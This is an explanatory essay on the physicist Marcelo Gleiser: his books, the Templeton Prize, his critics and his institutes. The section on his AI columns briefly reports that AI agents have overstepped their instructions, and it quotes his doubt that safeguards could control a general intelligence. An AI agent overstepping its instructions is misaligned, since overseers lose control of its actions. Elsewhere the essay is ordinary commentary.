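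That is a good answer to the practical limits, but it does not address the horizon or Gödel's theorem. Primack ended by saying that "in science, the optimists always win", because only people who think a profound discovery is possible will try to make it. Gleiser regards his own view as the optimistic one, since an endless search always has more to find. Primack has a point about unification, though, because physicists who believe that a deeper unity is a fantasy are unlikely to be the ones who find it, if it exists.

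### Humancentrism

*A Tear* also contained the beginnings of a moral argument. Gleiser suspected that scientists who expect the universe to be full of life are projecting a wish not to be alone, and he thought life was more precious for being rare. He later called this outlook "humancentrism". The Templeton Prize announcement defines it as the doctrine that modern science has returned humankind to the metaphorical centre of creation by revealing the improbability of our planet and the rarity of beings who can understand that they are alive.

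*The Dawn of a Mindful Universe* (2023) develops the idea into a manifesto. *Sacralizing Nature* (Musso, 2024) sets out the reasoning. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and later scientists stretched this into a general rule that nothing about the Earth is special. Since 1995 astronomers have found planets round other stars so varied that a true twin of the Earth may not exist, and no one has detected life elsewhere. Gleiser concludes that the more we learn about the universe, the more significant we become, and that the opposite belief helped cause the ecological crisis. In his own summary, he calls for a revolution in thinking under the name "biocentrism", arguing that we belong to nature and do not stand above it.

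Paolo Musso, an Italian philosopher who sits on an international committee on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, agrees with most of this but doubts that we can infer much from having found no signs of alien life. Gleiser himself explains that instruments are not yet good enough to find such signs in the atmospheres of distant planets. Musso says that current software recognises only one kind of radio signal, on a single frequency, which aliens would probably send only if they meant to contact us. Other signals may have already arrived unnoticed.

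Musso prefers another of Gleiser's arguments, which would still hold if we discovered aliens. Even among many civilisations, ours would have a point of view that no other shares. The astronomer Yvan Dutil once observed that half of our literature would mean nothing to a species whose planet had no moon. This argument is safer than the one from rarity, but it can't put humans in particular at the centre, because every species with a point of view has a unique one. Neither argument establishes a duty by itself. Many rare things are worthless, so both arguments need a further premise, that living and understanding matter.

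Musso also disputes some of the history. In the medieval picture, the centre of the universe was its lowest place, with hell at the middle of the Earth, so Copernicus raised the Earth's status by moving it into the heavens. Musso also thinks Gleiser is wrong to treat monotheistic religions as inherently remote from nature. He adds that scientists and Indigenous peoples, the allies Gleiser hopes for, are too few to bring about the change Gleiser wants without the large religions. Publishers Weekly was harsher, calling *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe* "underwhelming".

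### The Blind Spot

Gleiser wrote *The Blind Spot* (2024) with Evan Thompson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, and Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester. Frank had already praised Gleiser's *The Island of Knowledge* at KPBS (2014), in what he admitted was "obviously not an unbiased review". The new book applies the old warning about models and reality to science as a whole.

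For example, people feel hot and cold, notice that liquids expand when warm, build thermometers, agree on a scale, and eventually explain temperature by the motion of molecules. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson think it is backwards to then treat the moving molecules as the reality and the feeling as a by-product, because every stage of the work depended on somebody's experience. They call this mistake a "surreptitious substitution" in the first chapter of *The Blind Spot*. In *Book Excerpt* (2024), they say that students absorb this outlook from school science onwards as an unstated assumption.

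Nautilus' *What Science Forgets* summarises their history of the problem. Greek philosophers, and then seventeenth-century physicists, divided reality into an inner, subjective half and an outer, objective half. Science made enormous progress by dealing only with the outer half. This left scientists with no place for experience in their account of reality, and many dismissed it as an illusion or a side effect.

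The three authors object to physicalism, the view that everything real is physical, not to scientific results. In an earlier essay, also called *The Blind Spot*, they describe physicalism as a philosophical idea that does not follow from anything science has found. One of their reasons is a dilemma named after the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it means whatever some future physics will describe, nobody can say what the claim means.

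The book's subtitle, "Why Science Cannot Ignore Human Experience", can be read as two different claims. The first is that all science begins in experience and that scientists never get outside it. Few would deny this, and it's a useful corrective to talk of a "God's-eye view". The second is that a physical account of the world must therefore leave something out. This needs more argument, because what we need in order to discover a fact need not be part of the fact. Astronomers needed eyes to find Neptune, for example, but eyes play no part in its orbit. The book's argument applies best to consciousness, which is the hard case because experience is the thing to be explained.

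Segall's *Review of "The Blind Spot"* (2024) welcomed the book as an "urgent philosophical intervention". The Biologist's review, *The Blind Spot*, called it important and credited it with "piercing insights". In another review titled *The Blind Spot* (2024), the science writer Brian Clegg gave it four stars for a central message he found fascinating, but he thought some sections were dull and complained of too much history of science, some of it shaky. The book appears to equate phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, with caloric, an imaginary fluid of heat.

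### Is cosmology in crisis?

Six months before the book appeared, Frank and Gleiser applied similar ideas to their own field in the *New York Times*. They had also written there in 2015 about a "crisis in physics" over string theory and unobservable universes, as Frank recalled at Michigan Public (2016).

Frank and Gleiser's *The Story of Our Universe May Be Starting To Unravel* (2023) discussed problems with the standard model of cosmology, the account of how the universe developed after the Big Bang. The James Webb Space Telescope had found large galaxies that seemed to have formed earlier than the model allowed. Measurements of the expansion rate from the early universe disagreed with those from nearby stars, and better data had made the disagreement clearer. Cosmologists had also patched the model repeatedly, with dark matter, dark energy and inflation. Frank and Gleiser wrote that another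 patch might be enough, but that it might also be time for a "radical departure". They mentioned Smolin's proposal, with the philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger, that the laws of physics change over time, and John Wheeler's idea that acts of observation help to shape even the past. They conceded it was far from obvious how such ideas would explain the data.

Horgan, whose *The End of Science* Gribbin had contrasted with Gleiser's view, replied within weeks. In *The Big Bang Theory Is True. Deal With It*, Horgan (2023) said he had heard nearly the same worries at a 1990 meeting of leading cosmologists, where the physicist David Schramm told him, "Just because you can't predict tornadoes doesn't mean the earth isn't round." Horgan suspected that Frank and Gleiser hoped for a revolution because the field was becoming dull.

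The headline of that reply is aimed at a claim the essay did not make. Frank and Gleiser questioned the standard model, and according to a column at Big Think, which hosts their blog, the Big Bang picture of an evolving universe is not seriously in question. But their essay was easy to misread. Lerner (2023), who rejects the Big Bang, welcomed it as a step towards open debate on whether the universe is expanding. Horgan's tornado comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who doubts the whole framework because some galaxies are unexplained.

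In University of Texas at Austin's *Is Cosmology in Crisis?*, five working cosmologists disagreed about how serious the problems were. Mike Boylan-Kolchin said that some early galaxies looked bigger than the standard model allows, which would be a real problem if the inferences from the data were right. Karl Gebhardt answered that the claims rested on a handful of objects. He also recalled that astronomers once argued over whether the expansion rate was 50 or 100, and had since narrowed the dispute to 67 and 72. Julian Muñoz thought the present dispute was more significant because the two current values come from entirely different techniques, while the earlier ones came from broadly similar techniques. Most of the panel doubted that an upheaval in fundamental physics was coming.

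The evidence from galaxies now looks like less of a problem for the standard model of cosmology. Months before the essay, Quanta Magazine's *Standard Model of Cosmology Survives JWST's Surprising Finds* (2023) reported that astronomers were rethinking how galaxies form without changing the cosmological model. A study by Muñoz and astronomers at Johns Hopkins University, described in McDonald Observatory's *Discovery of Unexpected Ultra-Massive Galaxies May Not Rewrite Cosmology*, reached the same conclusion, as does IAI's *The James Webb Space Telescope reveals an early universe much stranger than we thought*, written after the telescope's first four years. The essay's stronger evidence was the disagreement over the expansion rate. A persistent disagreement could come from an undetected error in one of the methods, so it does not by itself point to the flaw in the model that Frank and Gleiser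 said the trend suggested.

### Columns, television and artificial intelligence

Gleiser has reached most of his audience outside his books. He wrote more than 900 weekly columns for *Folha de São Paulo*, Brazil's largest newspaper, and presented two science series on TV Globo, the country's main network. In 2009 he co-founded 13.7, a blog at America's National Public Radio named after the age of the universe in billions of years, and wrote more than 400 articles for it. The blog moved to the magazine *Orbiter* in 2018 as 13.8, to match a newer estimate of that age, and later to Big Think.

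Some of these columns deal with artificial intelligence. In summarizing one on its Gleiser page, Big Think calls AI "nothing to fear" for now but asks what will happen as it develops rapidly in the years ahead. The column first ran in Orbiter as *It Became Like a God*, almost certainly in 2019, since it treats a 2018 paper as last year's. Gleiser did not object to narrow programs, which do one kind of job, as long as they stayed on task. But he worried that a general intelligence would have only itself to care for, and that people who expect safeguards to control it "may be as deluded as Viktor Frankenstein was". He was reassured mainly by his belief that such a machine was "a faraway dream". That is less reassuring now, because by late 2026 a single model could write software, prove new theorems and work for hours on its own, and developers had reported agents that overstepped their instructions.

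In *Fear of the Future*, published in Orbiter around 2018, Gleiser was more concerned with unemployment. He called it "reckless and irresponsible" to continue AI research merely because we can, and wanted safeguards in place long before any machine could threaten the species. He also wrote that we do not know what it would mean for a machine to be self-aware. *The Blind Spot* has separate chapters on cognition and consciousness. The publisher's description, on LoveReading's page for Evan Thompson, lists "AI and the mind" among the puzzles that the book's authors trace to the neglect of experience.

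## Why did he win the Templeton Prize, and what institutions has he built?

Gleiser's writing on the limits of science won him the Templeton Prize on 19 March 2019, his 60th birthday. The investor John Templeton established the prize in 1972, and the John Templeton Foundation of Pennsylvania awards it every year. In 2019 it was worth £1.1 million, or about $1.4 million. It is larger than a Nobel Prize by design, according to Physics Today, and about a quarter of the first 49 winners were physicists. Mother Teresa was the first winner, and later ones include the Dalai Lama and the physicist Freeman Dyson.

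### Science as a spiritual pursuit

The foundation chose Gleiser mainly for his work as a public intellectual. In the Templeton Prize announcement, it credited him with revealing "the historical, philosophical, and cultural links between science, the humanities, and spirituality". Heather Templeton Dill, the foundation's president, said Gleiser's work showed joy and awe, two values especially important to her grandfather, the foundation's founder. Evan Thompson, who later co-wrote *The Blind Spot* with Gleiser, sent a letter endorsing the nomination.

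Gleiser often describes science as an "engagement with the mysterious". In a Scientific American interview, *Atheism Is Inconsistent with the Scientific Method, Prizewinning Physicist Says* (2019), he explained that people wondered where they came from long before science existed, and that research on the origins of the universe and of life continues that search. He is an agnostic who left organised religion early. "Some people go to temple on Sundays. I go to the mountains," he said in Dartmouth's *Marcelo Gleiser Wins the 2019 Templeton Prize* (2019).

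He does not think religion can replace science. He told Physics Today that science differs because scientists eventually get data that help them choose between the possibilities. He also opposes biblical literalism and sees no place for religious texts in explaining natural phenomena, according to Christianity Today's *Templeton Prize Winner* (2019). His spirituality is a feeling of awe towards the unknown that an atheist could share.

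### Is atheism unscientific?

Gleiser nevertheless says that atheism is inconsistent with the scientific method. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists may affirm or deny a hypothesis only if they have evidence.
2. Nobody has evidence for God or against God.
3. Atheists categorically deny that God exists.
4. Atheists therefore claim more than a scientist could.

Gleiser calls atheism "belief in nonbelief" and thinks the consistent position is to make no final statement. "I'll keep an open mind because I understand that human knowledge is limited," he told the AFP news agency, as quoted in ABS-CBN's *Physicist Marcelo Gleiser*.

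The usual reply is that most atheists make no such categorical denial. Steven Novella, a neurologist and prominent sceptic, wrote in The NESS's *Marcelo Gleiser Talks Science and Philosophy* (2019) that the argument does not apply to people who merely lack belief in any god, but he otherwise found nothing to disagree with. He holds that science has to be agnostic about any idea that no observation could disprove. He still does not believe such ideas, and he does not treat them as equally likely to be true or false.

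Many philosophers do define atheism as the claim that there is no god, but one can make that claim provisionally, as scientists make theirs. Even Richard Dawkins, one of the "New Atheists" whom Gleiser opposes, did not claim certainty in *The God Delusion* (2006). He placed himself at six on a seven-point scale of disbelief. In the prize announcement, Gleiser objected to affirming God's non-existence "with certainty". That qualification makes his argument sound, but it also means the argument applies to few atheists.

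The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Templeton Prize winner spouts more nonsense in Scientific American* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), also rejected the claim that there is no evidence against God. Gleiser had quoted the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Coyne, following the physicist Victor Stenger, answered that it is when the thing in question should have left evidence. For example, after many failed searches for the Loch Ness monster, it is sensible to conclude that it doesn't exist.

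Probability theory supports Coyne here. Suppose someone thinks the monster has an even chance of existing, and a sonar search would detect a real one nine times in ten and never give a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, they should lower that chance to about 9 per cent. If the search would detect a real monster only one time in ten, they should lower it only to about 47 per cent.

Whether the lack of evidence counts against God therefore depends on which god one means, a question Gleiser raises in the interview. A god who heals people when strangers pray for them should leave a trace in medical records. In 2006 Herbert Benson and colleagues reported a trial, funded mostly by the Templeton Foundation, of about 1,800 heart-surgery patients. Among patients who did not know whether anyone was praying for them, those who received prayers had about as many complications as those who did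 not. A god who started the universe and never intervened again would leave no such trace, so Gleiser's agnosticism about that god is hard to fault.

### Objections to the prize

Coyne's other complaint was about money. He asked why Gleiser criticised atheists but spared believers, who also go beyond the evidence, and answered that "the answer is one word: Templeton". He had first attacked the award the day it was announced, in *Templeton Prize awarded to physicist for blending science and woo* (2019) on Why Evolution Is True, though he admitted that he did not know Gleiser's work.

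The charge is too strong. Gleiser criticizes some believers by opposing biblical literalism, and he argued against final theories in *A Tear at the Edge of Creation* five years before the foundation agreed to fund his institute. Coyne and Gleiser also disagree less than Coyne's tone suggests, since Coyne accepts that science cannot settle moral questions by itself.

A better objection does not depend on Gleiser's motives. In 2013 the cosmologist Sean Carroll wrote in *Slate* that he would not take the foundation's money because he thought scientists who did so lent their reputations to the idea that science and religion are paths to the same truth. Many past winners received the prize for trying to align science with faith, an effort Novella likewise regards as hopeless.

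Some believers' reactions show what Carroll was worried about. Roberto Covolan, a physicist who led the Brazilian Association of Christians in Science, told Christianity Today he was glad that scientists like Gleiser recognised aspects of the universe that may lie beyond science. He added that for believers, these "definitely point to transcendence". Gleiser himself draws no such conclusion. Christianity Today disclosed that it also receives money from the foundation.

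Neither Gleiser nor the foundation seems to have answered Coyne directly. In the interview with Scientific American, Gleiser acknowledged that the foundation liked his message. He also responded to the worry that talk of humility is dangerous when science faces open hostility. He said that people will trust scientists who are honest about what science cannot do, and that he was more troubled by physicists such as Stephen Hawking and Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed to have solved the origin of the universe. His response is a reasonable defence of his message but doesn't address who funds it.

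### The Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Engagement

The foundation supported Gleiser before it gave him the prize. Dartmouth announced the Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Engagement (ICE) in October 2015, with Gleiser as director, and planned for it to begin work in July 2016, so accounts differ on its founding year.

ICE's purpose was to bring scientists and humanities scholars together on questions neither can answer alone, such as whether we have free will. Gleiser's introduction to the project's later book, printed as *Book Excerpt from Great Minds Don't Think Alike*, starts from a 1959 lecture by C. P. Snow, a British physicist and novelist. Snow feared that Western intellectual life was splitting into two cultures, one literary and one scientific.

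Dartmouth's *New Institute Will Bridge Science and Humanities* (2015) put the foundation's grant at $3.5 million over three years. A month later, the student newspaper's *Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Engagement created to bridge science and humanities* (The Dartmouth, 2015) reported $2.5 million from the foundation and $1.5 million from the College. The university's own figure is probably more reliable, but on either account the foundation paid for most of the project. In 2019 Dartmouth described the ICE grant as "separate from today's award", though the same foundation funded both.

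The money went into three programmes. Fellows came to Dartmouth for up to one term to work on interdisciplinary projects. ICE also planned two free online courses, the first of which, "Question Reality!", grew out of a Dartmouth class in which Gleiser combined physics, philosophy and religion. Gleiser moderated the most visible programme, a series of public dialogues in large theatres. The plan was to follow each dialogue with a workshop for 20 to 30 people, whom Gleiser called his "ambassadors" because he hoped they would carry the conversation further.

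Gleiser held nine dialogues between autumn 2016 and autumn 2019, according to the abstract of his 2022 book *Great Minds Don't Think Alike*, which contains edited versions. The first, in New York, was on consciousness, with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the philosopher David Chalmers.

### A physicist and a Buddhist on what is real

The second dialogue, in February 2017, drew about 1,250 people to a San Francisco theatre. The speakers were Sean Carroll, who took part despite his objections to the foundation, and B. Alan Wallace, a Buddhist scholar whom the Dalai Lama ordained as a monk. A week later, Gleiser published an account of the event, *Alan Wallace and Sean Carroll on The Nature of Reality*, through the Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Engagement.

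Carroll argued that physicists already know what people, rocks and stars are made of. Quarks form protons and neutrons, which combine with electrons to form atoms, and four forces govern how everything interacts. Much remains unknown, including the nature of dark matter, but he thought new discoveries would not overturn this account of ordinary matter. He concluded that there is no life after death. As he had reasoned in *The Big Picture* (2016), a mind that outlived its brain would need something else to carry its memories, and experiments would already have detected any unknown particle or force that could act on the brain's atoms strongly enough to do so.

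Wallace replied that this was an unfounded extrapolation, because explaining a great deal about matter does not show that everything is matter or that the mind is only a state of the brain. He said that people in the East had studied the mind for thousands of years, but Western scientists had ignored their findings because the findings did not fit scientific methods. He believes that reality rests on a nonhuman kind of mind that people can reach in deep meditation.

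Carroll held that mind emerges from matter and that humans are a cosmic accident, while Wallace held that mind precedes matter. When Wallace pointed to the mystery of consciousness, Carroll answered that a brain state can be complex and poorly understood and still be only a brain state.

Carroll has the stronger case where Wallace relies on meditation. If a universal mind affects what meditators later say about it, it must somehow move atoms in their brains, and physicists know a lot about what moves atoms. If it has no such effect, the meditators would have said the same things without it, so their reports are not evidence for it. But Carroll's list of particles doesn't explain why brain activity is accompanied by experience at all. Chalmers had named this the "hard problem" of consciousness, and Wallace was right that physics has not solved it.

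Gleiser took neither side. In his closing remarks he called for humility, given how little we know about ourselves and the world. He later praised the Mind and Life Institute, which teaches modern science to Buddhist monks. He did correct Carroll's claim that physicists win the Nobel Prize for proving Einstein wrong. Gleiser predicted a Nobel for the detection of gravitational waves, which had proved Einstein right, and the detection won the prize that October.

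In another dialogue in *Great Minds Don't Think Alike*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the astronomer Jill Tarter discussed human, machine and extraterrestrial intelligence. Churchland said that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, would have to start from scratch if one small rule changed, according to Chicago Ideas' *Is it possible to know what our future holds?*. That was a fair point about AlphaGo, but current general-purpose models can often follow a changed rule after reading a description of it. Churchland also warned that scientific predictions more than five to ten years ahead are guesswork.

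Tarter compared the explored part of space to a single glass of water from Earth's oceans. She believed extraterrestrial life must exist. Her comparison supports Musso's objection to Gleiser's argument from the rarity of life.

### Is ICE still active?

The John Templeton Foundation said on its grant page that it hoped ICE would become "an enduring part of Dartmouth", but ICE has most likely been dormant since about 2021. The most recent event on its list of past dialogues is an online meeting from June 2021. In 2024 Gleiser spoke of having directed ICE for five years, which also suggests an end in 2021 if counted from July 2016. The ICE website still lists him as director, but it is out of date, as is Dartmouth's directory, and his newer centre describes him as ICE's "founder and past director". ICE's recorded talks remain online.

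### The Island of Knowledge in Tuscany

Gleiser's newer centre, near Siena in Italy, is named after his 2014 book. He founded it with his wife, Kari Gleiser, a clinical psychologist, and it also hosts leadership retreats and training for psychotherapists. The Gleisers run its think tank, the "Incubator for Human Flourishing", with William Egginton, a literary scholar at Johns Hopkins University. The think tank opened in autumn 2024 with a three-year grant from the Templeton Foundation for nine meetings, according to Dartmouth's *Marcelo Gleiser Launches Interdisciplinary Think Tank* (2024). The foundation has supported him three times, counting the prize.

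The format is nearly the reverse of ICE's. Small groups of scientists, humanities scholars and artists meet by invitation only for five days of discussion at a sixteenth-century private church. The public hears about the discussions afterwards, through publications and a podcast. The stated aim, on the Island of Knowledge's *Think Tank* page, is to give humankind a new story about itself that creates a sense of common purpose strong enough to overcome tribal divisions. Gleiser had already called for such a "unifying myth" in 2019.

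The first meeting, in October 2024, was about the many kinds of intelligence, from animals to AI. Thompson and Frank attended, along with the ecologist Monica Gagliano, the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn and others. By September 2026, six more meetings had covered the definition of life, human flourishing, purpose in the universe, "rational mysticism", the emergence of agency, and awe. A group that includes two of Gleiser's co-authors is less likely to disagree as openly as Carroll and Wallace did on stage.

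In November 2026 the podcast Wonder Cabinet released a conversation that Strainchamps had recorded with Gleiser and Frank at the centre. Gleiser said that for Copernicus, Kepler and Newton, science was "almost like a prayer". He and Frank argued that scientists later came to treat nature as dead matter to be extracted and burned, and that the remedy is to "resacralize" the world. They hoped to draw on Brazil's Indigenous traditions and on philosophers such as the early Indian Buddhist Nagarjuna.

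The history is accurate for Kepler and Newton, who believed they were studying God's work. The remedy depends on people taking better care of what they hold sacred, and the evidence for that is mixed. Villagers in parts of India and West Africa have protected sacred groves for generations while the forest around them disappeared, but the Ganges, sacred to hundreds of millions of Hindus, is one of the most polluted large rivers in the world.
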